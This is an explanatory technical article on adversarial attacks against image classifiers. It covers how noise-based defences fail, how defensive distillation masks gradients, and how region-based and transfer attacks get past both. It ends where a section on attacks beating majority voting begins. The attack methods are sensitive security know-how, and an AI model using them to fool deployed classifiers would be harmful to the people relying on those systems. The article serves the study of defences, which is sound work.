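# Adversarial attacks optimised over a region, and the random input noise they survive

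## Why random noise undoes some adversarial examples and not others

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a bagel that a neural network labels as a piano after a change too faint for a person to notice. For many such examples, adding random noise to the altered picture often restores the correct label. Adding noise to every input before classifying it therefore seemed a promising defence that needs little computation. Attackers responded by searching for alterations that fool the classifier across a whole neighbourhood of the altered picture, including its noisy copies.

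Whether random noise undoes an adversarial example depends mostly on how far the altered input is past the border between the right label and the wrong one, and on the shape of that border.

### Scores, distortions and attacks

A classifier reads an input $x$ as a list of numbers and computes one raw score per class, called a logit in a neural network. Here $f(x)_i$ denotes the logit of class $i$, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The inputs at which the two leading classes tie form a surface called the decision boundary, and an attack pushes the input across it. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1.

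The attacker's change $\delta$ is the perturbation, and its size is the distortion. Researchers measure distortion in several ways. The L2 distortion is the straight-line length of $\delta$, the L-infinity distortion is the largest change to any single value, and the root mean square is the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of values. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common limit, gives 0.031 in L-infinity and in root mean square but 1.74 in L2, so comparing distortions from different papers requires converting them to the same measure.

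An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it give one label chosen in advance, such as "piano". A white-box attacker knows the model and the defence, a grey-box attacker knows only the model, and a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, either the scores or just the final label.

With white-box access the standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

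$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left\{x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right\}.$$

$L$ is a loss that is high when the classifier does badly on the true label $y$. Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. The attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner instead looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising

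$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + c\,g(x'), \qquad g(x') = \max\left\{f(x')_y - \max_{i\neq y} f(x')_i,\; 0\right\}.$$

The function $g$ is the margin loss, which is the gap between the logit of the true class and the highest logit among the other classes, with a floor of zero. It reaches zero when a wrong class's logit equals that of the true class. Beyond that point, further distortion adds to the attack's total loss without reducing $g$, so the attack tends to stop at the boundary. A common variant replaces the floor of zero with a negative number, which makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by a set amount. Dividing the logit gap by the length of its gradient gives a rough estimate of the distance to the boundary.

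### What the attacker has to survive

Defenders use noise in at least three ways. The simplest is to classify a single noisy copy of the input. A majority vote classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common label, so an adversarial example that keeps its wrong label in 60% of draws will almost always fool a vote of a thousand copies. Defenders can also use noise to detect tampering, by flagging an input whose label or logits shift more under noise than a natural image's would.

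Attackers can choose among three objectives. In each row below, $\delta$ stays within the distortion limit, and $\eta$ is a further displacement that the attacker does not control.

| Objective | What the attacker solves | Survival it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at one point | $\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta, y)$ | The altered input itself, with no noise |
| Average loss over noise | $\max_{\delta} \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\, L(x+\delta+\eta, y)$ | Most noisy copies |
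| Worst loss over a ball | $\max_{\delta} \min_{\lVert\eta\rVert_2\le r} L(x+\delta+\eta, y)$ | Every point within distance $r$ |

The worst point in the ball, for the attacker, is the one where the classifier comes closest to being right. An attacker using Expectation over Transformation optimises the average objective instead, by averaging gradients over random draws. The average objective only approximates the survival rate, which is the share of noisy copies that the classifier still gets wrong, because a few copies with very high loss can offset several that the classifier gets right again.

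Average-case and worst-case robustness differ more than they appear to. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines average-case robustness as the probability that a label stays the same under noise, whereas ordinary adversarial robustness depends only on whether that probability is below one. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) compare a hard ball, which must lie entirely in the right class, with a soft ball, which needs only a set share of its points there. A single thin spike of another class stops the hard ball from growing but not the soft one.

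"Region" here means a neighbourhood in the space of inputs. *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples* (Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the word for a patch of the picture, such as a masked area, and confines its changes to that patch. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses it in a third sense, since its "region-based attack" searches for a polyhedron in which a nearest-neighbour or tree classifier assigns every input the same label.

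### A flat boundary

Suppose that the boundary near an adversarial example is flat and that the example lies a distance $m$ past it. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. Along any fixed direction, the noise then also has standard deviation $\sigma$. Only its component perpendicular to the boundary can carry the copy back, and that component has to exceed $m$. So

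$$\text{survival rate} = \Phi(m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An example exactly on the boundary survives half the time, one at $m=\sigma$ survives 84% of the time, and 99% survival takes $m = 2.33\sigma$. (Uniform noise of half-width $r$ gives nearly the same result with $\sigma = r/\sqrt{3}$, provided the perpendicular direction involves many pixels.)

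With $\sigma = 0.1$ the required margin is 0.23. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made the same calculation starting from the clean image in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, its nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. The noise is much longer than this margin. Each of the 3,072 values contributes 0.01 to the expected squared length, so a typical draw has length $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.54$, compared with 0.17 in three dimensions.

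An adversarial example with a margin of 0.23 can withstand random noise of length 5.5 because very little of the noise pushes it toward the decision boundary. The noise spreads its squared length evenly over 3,072 perpendicular directions, and only one of them crosses the boundary. The remaining 99.97% runs parallel to it and has no effect. The attacker, who knows which direction matters, can therefore make the example nearly immune by moving it an extra 0.23 in L2, or about one step per pixel value on the usual 0–255 scale. The ball objective requires a much larger margin because it covers every displacement as long as the noise. The example would have to sit 5.5 past the boundary, 24 times deeper, and nearly all of that distance would guard against a move straight back that random noise practically never makes.

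With two classes and a flat boundary between them, any adversarial example past the boundary keeps its wrong label in more than half the noise draws. A defence that takes a majority vote over enough noisy copies therefore still returns the wrong label. If voting helps, something other than a flat boundary is responsible.

Real networks partly follow the flat model. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the decision boundary's curvature is small enough, noise in a random direction in $d$ dimensions must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. For images of the size used with ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that factor is about 400. They also let the attacker search a random subspace of $m'$ dimensions for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, where the predicted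 factor is $\sqrt{d/m'}$. Across four networks, the measured factor was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction.

Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that produces 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find, and most test images fell close to what a flat decision boundary would predict. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$ were classified as "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack on the same panda found an error with a different label, "indri", at only 0.024.

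The model also accounts for an early result that seems to conflict with the idea that adversarial examples are merely fragile. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and drew 100 noisy copies of each image at every noise level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the adversarial distortion to move the images completely out of the adversarial class. This is expected if the boundary is flat. Noise as long as the distortion has a component perpendicular to the boundary that is only $1/\sqrt{d}$ as long. Their ImageNet network has 146,523 input values, so an overshoot of 1% of the distortion is already $3.8\sigma$.

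### Where the flat model fails

A flat boundary never sends back more than half of the noisy copies. Minimal adversarial examples often revert much more than that, as the experiments on majority voting found. Tabacof and Valle saw a hint of the same thing: in nearly all their ImageNet experiments, either every noisy copy kept its label or every copy lost it. (Their noise also carried the average value of the distortion, a uniform shift in brightness, which may explain part of this.)

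Curvature can produce such behaviour, and it takes surprisingly little. Let the wrong class's region bulge towards the clean image like the surface of a ball of radius $R$, with the adversarial example a depth $m$ inside. The parallel part of the noise, harmless before, now slides the copy sideways off the bulge. Over a sideways distance $\rho$ the surface falls away by about $\rho^2/2R$, and $\rho^2$ is close to $\sigma^2 d$, so

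$$\text{survival rate} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma} - \frac{\sigma d}{2R}\right).$$

If $R = 100$, eighteen times the length of the noise at $\sigma = 0.1$, the boundary would look flat on a plot. But with $d = 3072$, the surface falls away by 0.15 at this noise level, and an example on the boundary survives 6% of the time, compared with 50% for a flat boundary. The margin for 99% survival rises from 0.23 to 0.39. Curvature has much less effect when the noise is weak. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the same example would survive 44% of the time. For a less regular surface, $d/R$ becomes the sum of the curvatures over all directions, in which curvatures of opposite sign cancel. The effect of noise therefore depends on the average curvature, which several groups have tried to measure.

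In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the curvature of the decision boundary at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions. In the few remaining directions, it had both positive and negative curvature, with a consistent bias towards negative. An earlier version of the study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), reports that the average curvature has one sign near clean images (97% and 94% of the time for the two networks) and the opposite sign near adversarial ones (96% and 93%). A bulge in the boundary would be expected to produce this pattern, because its curvature has opposite signs when measured from opposite sides. The paper's text and table disagree about which sign goes with which kind of image, but both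 show the separation. The separation weakened when the perturbations were two or five times longer, so it applies to examples close to the boundary.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, have since found errors in the earlier formulas. On a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, where every curvature is 0.1, a formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli published in 2019 was off by about 150,000. They accept that the earlier work may have computed its own cases correctly, but the published magnitudes deserve little trust. The sign of the curvature is better supported. Paiton and colleagues used a corrected formula and trained networks with smooth activation functions, so that curvature exists everywhere, and again found that boundaries near images tend towards negative mean curvature after ordinary training. Adversarial training, in which the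 network learns from attacked images, made the boundaries flatter.

Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward towards x", which could mean either that it wraps around the image or that it bulges towards it. But they add that the boundary point nearest to an image can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds that point's distance from the image. That restriction applies only to a boundary that wraps around the image, so negative curvature is the bulge, which makes minimal examples revert more than half the time.

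This is partly consistent with the evidence for flatness. The 2016 theorem requires the curvature to shrink in proportion to $m'/d$, and the experiments went no lower than $m'/d = 1/100$. For a single random direction in CIFAR-10 the condition is about thirty times stricter, so those experiments do not rule out the slight curvature that matters for noise. Ford and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the bulge. With $R = 100$, a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ would put the nearest error at 0.08 rather than 0.23, and most of their images were not that far from the line. The bulge is probably real but varies in strength from image to image.

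The boundary also curves more in some directions than in others. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows slices through the same kind of boundary that range from flat to sharply curved, while in a slice along two random directions the boundary is far away. The 2018 curvature study found that different images share many of their curved directions. Adversarial perturbations had 60–64% of their length in the space of the top 200 shared directions, while random noise had 25%, as expected by chance for 200 dimensions out of 3,072. Noise confined to those 200 directions changed labels far more often than noise that avoided them. According to *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), the network uses the highly curved directions as its class features and hardly responds to the flat ones. Curvature also matters for attacks that use one fixed perturbation to fool a network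 on many images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) concludes that a flat model of the boundary cannot fully explain why these attacks work.

Adversarial examples are still not isolated points. Paiton and colleagues found more than 50 mutually perpendicular directions around every CIFAR-10 test image they tried in which the decision boundary was close, and the distance to the boundary usually grew smoothly between those directions. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that adversarial inputs must fill a very small volume, since otherwise a few random draws would find one. Both can be true, because fifty directions give an attacker many options but make up less than 2% of the image's dimensions, and random noise is spread across all of them.

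### How steady a label is near an adversarial example

Bell and colleagues measured stability directly, rather than curvature. Their statistic, 0.7-persistence, is the largest noise level up to which the network gives at least 70% of an image's noisy copies the same label as the image itself. For VGG16, an ImageNet network, it averaged 0.0146 for natural images of goldfinches and 0.0011 for adversarial versions, a thirteenfold difference. For the older AlexNet, the figures were 0.0155 and 0.0049.

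Low persistence alone does not prove that the boundary is curved, because an attack that stops early leaves its examples close to the boundary, and on a flat boundary persistence is just 1.9 times the distance to it. Better evidence is that persistence dropped just where the label changed along the straight line between a natural image and its adversarial version. With a flat boundary, persistence would be equal at equal distances on either side, so Bell and colleagues interpret the drop as curvature in favour of the original class. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) similarly places adversarial examples inside cones or sharply curved parts of the wrong class's region.

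The pattern reverses in very simple networks. When Bell and colleagues attacked single-layer networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the adversarial images were steadier under noise than natural ones. In the most heavily regularised network, their persistence was 12.22, against 1.92 for natural images. These attacks needed distortions about three times as large as those for the two-hidden-layer networks, and they left the images deep in the wrong class. In a large convolutional network, adversarial images were again less steady than natural ones, with persistence of 0.09 against 0.79. The fragility of adversarial examples under noise therefore varies with the network and with how far the attack goes past the boundary.

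Noise can remove the adversarial label without restoring the correct one. Bell and colleagues altered a goldfinch image so that VGG16 labelled it an indigo bunting, then raised the noise level step by step. "Goldfinch" soon regained the lead from "indigo bunting", but kept it only over a short range of noise levels before other classes overtook it. In some of their other examples, the original class never led at any noise level. A targeted attack can therefore fail under noise while the classifier remains wrong, in which case a majority vote over noisy copies returns a third label, neither the correct one nor the attacker's target.

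## The 2017 region-based attack on distilled networks

Random noise can also help the attacker. In *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) added fresh Gaussian noise to the image at every step of an attack. They called the attack region-based because each step works on a random point near the current image rather than the image itself. They mainly aimed to break defensive distillation, a training method that had stopped many earlier attacks, and to do so using only the network's output probabilities. They report that the noise raised the success rate on one distilled network from about 20% to over 85%. They also claim that the resulting adversarial examples withstand noise, but give no figures.

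### Defensive distillation

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which can include a temperature $T$:

$$p(x)_i = \frac{e^{f(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{f(x)_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together but never changes which class has the largest one, so the label stays the same.

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed training two networks of the same design. The first learns from the ordinary labels at a high temperature $T$, such as 100. Its output probabilities then replace the label of every training image, so a badly written seven might be labelled 60% "7" and 40% "1". The second network learns from these soft labels at the same temperature, and the defender sets $T$ back to 1 before using it.

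Papernot et al. expected training on soft labels to make the network smoother, so that it would react less to small changes in the input. They showed that for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradients of the probabilities, but conceded that the effect of returning to $T=1$ after training needed further analysis. In the first tests, against an attack that could change up to 112 input values, distillation at $T=100$ cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

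Training at temperature $T$ makes the logits about $T$ times larger, because the softmax divides them by $T$ and training still rewards confident answers. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) summed the absolute values of the logits on MNIST and found a mean of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T=100$. When the defender then sets $T$ back to 1, the softmax no longer scales the logits down.

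Lowering the temperature from $T$ to 1 after training raises the odds between any two classes to the power $T$. If the network favours "7" over "1" by nine to one at $T=100$, the odds at $T=1$ are $9^{100}$, or about $10^{95}$, to one. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probability of "1" as zero. Odds of three to one during training are enough to cause this at $T=100$, but at $T=5$ the odds must be about a billion to one.

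A gradient-based attack cannot find a direction to move in when the output probabilities are exactly 0 and 1. The derivative of $p_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_i p_j$ with respect to the logit of another class $j$, and both are zero when one class has all the probability. On CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues found that the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images after distillation at $T=100$, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took the tiny gradients as a sign of robustness.

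Researchers now call this gradient masking, meaning that a defence hides the gradients an attacker would use but leaves the adversarial examples where they were. Carlini and Wagner made small changes to the earlier attack, mainly dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax, and reached 96.4% targeted success on MNIST at $T=100$. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they attacked the logits directly and succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, the average distance to an adversarial example on MNIST had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05). In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (May 2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and named gradient masking as a cause.

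Carlini and Wagner found that the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, still failed after they divided the logits by $T$. This failure remains unexplained, but it shows that rounding to zero can't account for every failed attack on a distilled network.

### The attack with access to the logits

Liu and colleagues began with a white-box attack, which they called the $\epsilon$-neighbourhood attack. It looks for a targeted adversarial example in which no pixel value has moved by more than $\epsilon$. Each value of the altered image $x'$ must therefore lie between

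$$a=\max(x-\epsilon,\,0)\quad\text{and}\quad b=\min(x+\epsilon,\,1).$$

Many optimisers handle such limits badly. Liu and colleagues borrowed a substitution from Carlini and Wagner and wrote

$$x'=\frac{b-a}{2}\tanh(w)+\frac{b+a}{2}.$$

Since $\tanh(w)$ always lies between −1 and 1, every choice of $w$ gives a valid image within the limit. The optimiser can then change $w$ freely. It minimises a single term,

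$$L_t(x')=\max\left\{\max_{i\ne t} f(x')_i-f(x')_t,\;-\kappa\right\},$$

which is the margin loss for a target class $t$, with $\kappa$ as the required lead. Leaving out Carlini and Wagner's distortion term saves the search for the right balance between the two. On CIFAR-10, the new attack took 0.07 seconds per image compared with 1.18, and on ImageNet 4.27 compared with 79.80. In substance it is close to PGD, with the $\tanh$ substitution in place of the projection.

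The attack reached 100% success on ordinary networks with a limit of $\epsilon=50$ on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet, measured on the 0–255 pixel scale. Distilled CIFAR-10 networks needed $\epsilon$ of about 10. Liu and colleagues also stress that their largest change to any pixel value was much smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's L2-minimising attack, averaging 5.6 compared with 11.6 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had also published an L-infinity version, whose average largest change on a CIFAR-10 network of the same design was only 0.013, or 3.3 on the 0–255 scale, so the new attack's advantage was mostly speed.

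### From logits to probabilities

An attacker who sees only the output probabilities can't compute $L_t$ from the logits, but can replace each logit with the logarithm of the probability. At $T=1$, $\log p(x)_i = f(x)_i-\log\sum_k e^{f(x)_k}$. The sum is the same for every class, so it cancels in any difference:

$$\log p(x)_i-\log p(x)_j=f(x)_i-f(x)_j.$$

The loss depends only on such a difference, so the two versions are equal. *ZOO* (2017), a black-box attack posted three months earlier, had already used log-probabilities this way.

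On distilled networks, the equality held in theory but not in practice. Liu and colleagues found that the loss started at infinity, because it took the logarithm of a value stored as zero, and then settled at a positive number, which meant the attack had failed. They added noise to address this.

1. Start with the clean image, $x_0=x$.
2. Stop if the loss is no longer positive or the attack has used up its $N$ steps.
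3. Make a noisy copy of the current image, $x_i^{\text{noise}}=x_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$.
4. Compute the loss.
5. Use Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to turn the loss into a change $\delta_i$.
6. Apply that change to the image without the noise, $x_{i+1}=x_i+\delta_i$, and return to step 2.

In each round, the noise determines where the attack measures the loss. The attack then discards the noise, so it doesn't build up in the finished adversarial example.

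Step 4 of the printed algorithm computes the loss at $x$, the original image, but in the accompanying text, it is computed at the noisy copy. As printed, the noise would have no effect and the loss would never change, so the text is presumably right. Liu and colleagues add a small constant to every probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, but they don't give its value.

Liu and colleagues also don't explain how the attacker obtains the gradients that Adam needs. *ZOO* estimates them by changing the input slightly and observing how the output changes. A full gradient estimate takes two queries per input value, or 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, at every step. Liu and colleagues describe *ZOO* but don't say they used its method, and they report no query counts. If they computed the gradients by working backwards through the network, their attacker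 needed white-box access, even though the loss was based on the probabilities.

### Success at different temperatures

At $T=5$, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time without noise and more than 85% of the time with $\sigma=0.4$, the best noise level tried between 0 and 1. Stronger noise made the search too erratic, and the success rate fell. These rates are shares of all attempts, including any on images the network already misclassified.

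Networks distilled at higher temperatures were much harder to attack. For these, Liu and colleagues propose a "bypass" attack, which creates adversarial examples on a network distilled at a low temperature and then applies them to the higher-temperature networks. They tested examples created on five networks against eleven networks, with temperatures from 5 to 100.

| Temperature of the network used to make the examples | Success on that network | Range over all eleven networks | Success on the $T=100$ network |
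|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 78–87% | 79% |
| 10 | 64% | 53–67% | 56% |
| 20 | 56% | 44–56% | 47% |
| 70 | 42% | 29–42% | 36% |
| 100 | 27% | 24–31% | 27% |

Success depends heavily on which network the attacker used for the search and very little on which network classifies the result. Examples made at $T=5$ fool the $T=100$ network 79% of the time, about three times as often as examples made on the $T=100$ network itself. This suggests that adversarial examples are harder to find by searching the high-temperature network, but that the network is not much harder to fool.

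The direct success rate at $T=100$ is about 35% in the text but 26.6% in the table. The table entry closest to 35% is for examples made at $T=70$ and tested at $T=100$, so the figure in the text could come from misreading the table.

The sample also seems to have been small. The general set-up describes 1,000 images per dataset and nine target classes for each image, but every entry in the $T=5$ row is a multiple of 1/90, and every entry in the other four rows is a multiple of 1/45. Rates based on thousands of attempts would be very unlikely to fit that pattern. A natural guess is that the $T=5$ row used ten images with nine targets each and the other rows used five images. If so, 12 successes in 45 attempts would be consistent with a true rate from about 16% to 41%, and the gap between 27% and 35% could easily be due to chance. The rise from 20% to 85% is too large to be due to chance, even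 with only 90 attempts.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bypass attack is not strictly black-box, because it requires a second model distilled at a low temperature. They suggest that an attacker might find one if a company left an older version of its model online, or offered one version tuned for accuracy and another for security. But Carlini and Wagner had already attacked a distilled network without a second distilled model. They made examples on an undistilled MNIST network and, by requiring the target class to lead by a large margin, got nearly all of them to transfer to a network distilled at $T=100$.

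A black-box attack had already fooled distilled networks, although Liu and colleagues believed theirs was the first. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who asks a network to label a set of inputs, trains a substitute on those labels, and attacks the substitute. Examples made this way fooled MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, and the attacker needed only labels, not probabilities. Papernot and McDaniel cited this work as a successful attack on distillation six months before Liu and colleagues posted their paper.

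### An iron wall or a rounding error

Liu and colleagues explain why noise helps by picturing the image as a point inside the region of its original class. They say distillation turns the edge of that region into an "iron wall", and the point bounces back when it hits the wall. Noise moves the point to a new position with its own wall, part of which lies outside the old one, so the point can eventually leave the region.

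Their white-box results are hard to reconcile with this account. The $\epsilon$-neighbourhood attack crossed the same kind of boundary nearly every time, with a limit of about 10, compared with 7 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Carlini and Wagner's average L2 distances on CIFAR-10 were 0.60 with distillation and 0.33 without it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) used an attack that relies only on labels, so vanishing gradients can't affect it. Its median distortions imply that the distance is about 1.5 times as long with distillation as without it on CIFAR-10, and 1.1 times as long on MNIST. Distillation apparently moves the boundary outwards a little, at least on CIFAR-10, but an attacker who can find a direction that leads to the boundary can still cross it easily.

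A numerical explanation fits better. In exact arithmetic, the loss based on probabilities equals the loss based on logits, and the logit version almost always succeeds. The probability version must therefore fail because of how the computer represents the probabilities or how the attack estimates its gradients, not because of the boundary, which is the same in both cases.

The small constant that Liu and colleagues added probably makes matters worse. Call it $\Delta$. The part of the loss that concerns the target class becomes $-\log(p_t+\Delta)$, and its gradient is

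$$-\frac{p_t}{p_t+\Delta}\,\nabla\log p_t.$$

When $p_t$ is much larger than $\Delta$, the fraction is close to 1 and the constant has little effect. When $p_t$ is much smaller, the gradient nearly vanishes. For example, with $\Delta=10^{-10}$ and a target probability of $10^{-30}$, the gradient is $10^{20}$ times too small. The loss then flattens out at about $-\log\Delta$, which is positive. This matches the failed runs, in which the loss settled at a positive value.

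Random sampling is sensible on a plateau because some noisy copies of the image will land where the target's probability is no longer negligible and the gradient points in a useful direction. Distilled networks do have such places, since Papernot and colleagues found that 172 of their 10,000 CIFAR-10 images still had average gradients above 0.001 at $T=100$. Adam also helps because it scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so even a weak gradient can move the image by a normal amount. More generally, *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves that adding Gaussian noise during an attack smooths the gradient, and that stronger noise smooths it more.

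This explanation also covers the effect of temperature. Multiplying the logits by $T$ narrows the strip along the boundary where the target's probability exceeds $\Delta$ by roughly a factor of $T$. At $T=100$ the strip would be about a twentieth as wide as at $T=5$, so random noise would hit it less often. Examples found at $T=5$ still work at $T=100$ because the boundary has hardly moved.

None of this is proved, since Liu and colleagues didn't report how often the probabilities were zero at the noisy points. One could settle it by running the attack at $\sigma=0$ with log-probabilities computed directly from the logits, which avoids the rounding. If success rose from 20% to near 100%, the noise was only making up for lost precision. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) suggests that success would rise, since it argues that defensive distillation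 is inherently incapable of stopping targeted attacks. The algebra also supports this prediction, because when the target's probability is close to zero, the derivative of its logarithm with respect to the target's logit is close to 1.

### Whether the examples survive noise

Liu and colleagues claim that defenders can't remove the target label by adding noise that is no stronger than the noise used during the attack. They write that the attack's success with added noise "can be as high as" its success without it. They argue that because the attack optimises over a region, the points around the finished example are also adversarial. They give no table, curve or survival rate to support this.

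The claim has some merit. Reducing the loss at one random noisy copy per step is a crude way to reduce the average loss over the noise, the second of the attacker's three objectives set out earlier. An attack run for long enough would tend to produce examples whose noisy copies mostly get the target label. It would not achieve the worst-case objective of making every point in the region adversarial.

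The attack's weak point is its stopping rule, which ends the attack as soon as the loss is no longer positive. If the attack checks the loss at the image itself, it stops when the image has barely entered the target class, and on a flat boundary only about half of the noisy copies would keep the target label. If it checks the loss at a noisy copy, a single copy that happens to fall in the target class can end the attack before the image itself has crossed the boundary. A large $\kappa$ doesn't help, since the attack still stops at zero.

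The noise level makes the claim even more demanding. Liu and colleagues don't state the pixel scale for $\sigma$ or which dataset they used for these runs, but they scale their images from 0 to 1. On that scale, $\sigma=0.4$ is very strong noise, equal to 102 steps out of 255. If the boundary were flat, an example would have to lie 0.93 past it in L2 to survive 99% of the time. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the average distance needed to reach the boundary of a distilled CIFAR-10 network was 0.60, so the example would have to lie further past the boundary than the original image was from it. That may be feasible, but Liu and colleagues report neither the distortion of their region-based examples nor the limit $\epsilon$ they used.

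A convincing test would also add the same noise to clean images, as a control, and count how many get the target label. Under noise this strong, a network trained without noisy images may give most inputs the same few labels, whatever they show. An adversarial example might then keep its target label because of the noise rather than the attack.

Nobody appears to have published such a test or reused the attack. The most similar attack appeared three months later. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) averaged the gradient over several noisy copies of the input at each step. They noted that their objective increases robustness to Gaussian noise, but they wanted examples that fool other models, and their discussion of related work doesn't mention the region-based attack. OptMargin's creators, who also published their attack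 in 2018, did measure directly how well adversarial examples survive when a defender classifies points all around them.

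## Majority voting over noisy copies, and the OptMargin attack

Because minimal adversarial examples easily lose their wrong label under noise, a majority vote over noisy copies should often restore the correct one. Cao and Gong tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017). The vote left accuracy on clean images unchanged and cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks from 100% to below 20% on MNIST and below 7% on CIFAR-10. He, Li and Song's OptMargin attack, introduced in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (2018), then reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. Cao and Gong's name for the vote, region-based classification, is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' region-based attack.

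### Ten thousand points around a zero

Cao and Gong started with one handwritten 0. They used three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimise the L2 distortion, the L-infinity distortion and the number of changed pixels (L0). With each version they made nine adversarial images, one for each digit from 1 to 9. Around the clean digit and each adversarial image, they drew 10,000 random points from a cube in which every pixel value could move by up to 0.3 but stayed between 0 and 1. The network labelled almost all the points around the clean digit as 0. It also labelled a majority of the points as 0 around most of the 27 adversarial images.

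If the noise had averaged zero, a flat boundary would have left at least half of those points with the wrong label. But most pixels in an MNIST digit are black and can't get any darker, so sampling from this cube brightens them by 0.15 on average. This uniform shift could move an image across even a flat boundary. It can't be the whole explanation, because the vote also reversed most minimal examples on CIFAR-10, where far fewer pixel values are at the limits and the noise was much weaker.

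### Choosing the size of the cube

The half-width $r$ of the cube must be large enough to move the noisy copies of an adversarial example out of the wrong class, but small enough that clean images keep their labels. Cao and Gong chose $r$ using only clean images, since a defender may not have the attacker's examples. They held back 5,000 training images, raised $r$ from zero in steps of 0.01, and kept the last value at which the vote was at least as accurate on those images as the network alone.

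This gave $r=0.3$ on MNIST and $r=0.02$ on CIFAR-10, or about 5 steps on the 0–255 scale. With 1,000 noisy copies per vote, accuracy on the test images was 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10, the same as without the vote. Defensive distillation and an early form of adversarial training both lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to about 88%. The vote needs no retraining, so a defender can add it to an existing network, but every prediction takes 1,000 runs.

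Uniform noise with $r=0.3$ has a standard deviation of 0.17, between the average persistence of adversarial images (0.09) and natural images (0.79) in Bell and colleagues' large MNIST network. The rule gives a standard deviation far below 0.79, presumably because accuracy starts to fall as soon as the least persistent natural images change label.

The rule doesn't account for how far past the boundary an attacker might go. On CIFAR-10, where clean images tolerate little noise, it gives a cube one-fifteenth as wide as on MNIST. A typical noise sample from that cube has an L2 length of 0.64, more than three times the 0.19 that Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack needed on average. But an attacker who knows the direction of the boundary doesn't have to match the length of the noise.

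### The attacks that got past the vote

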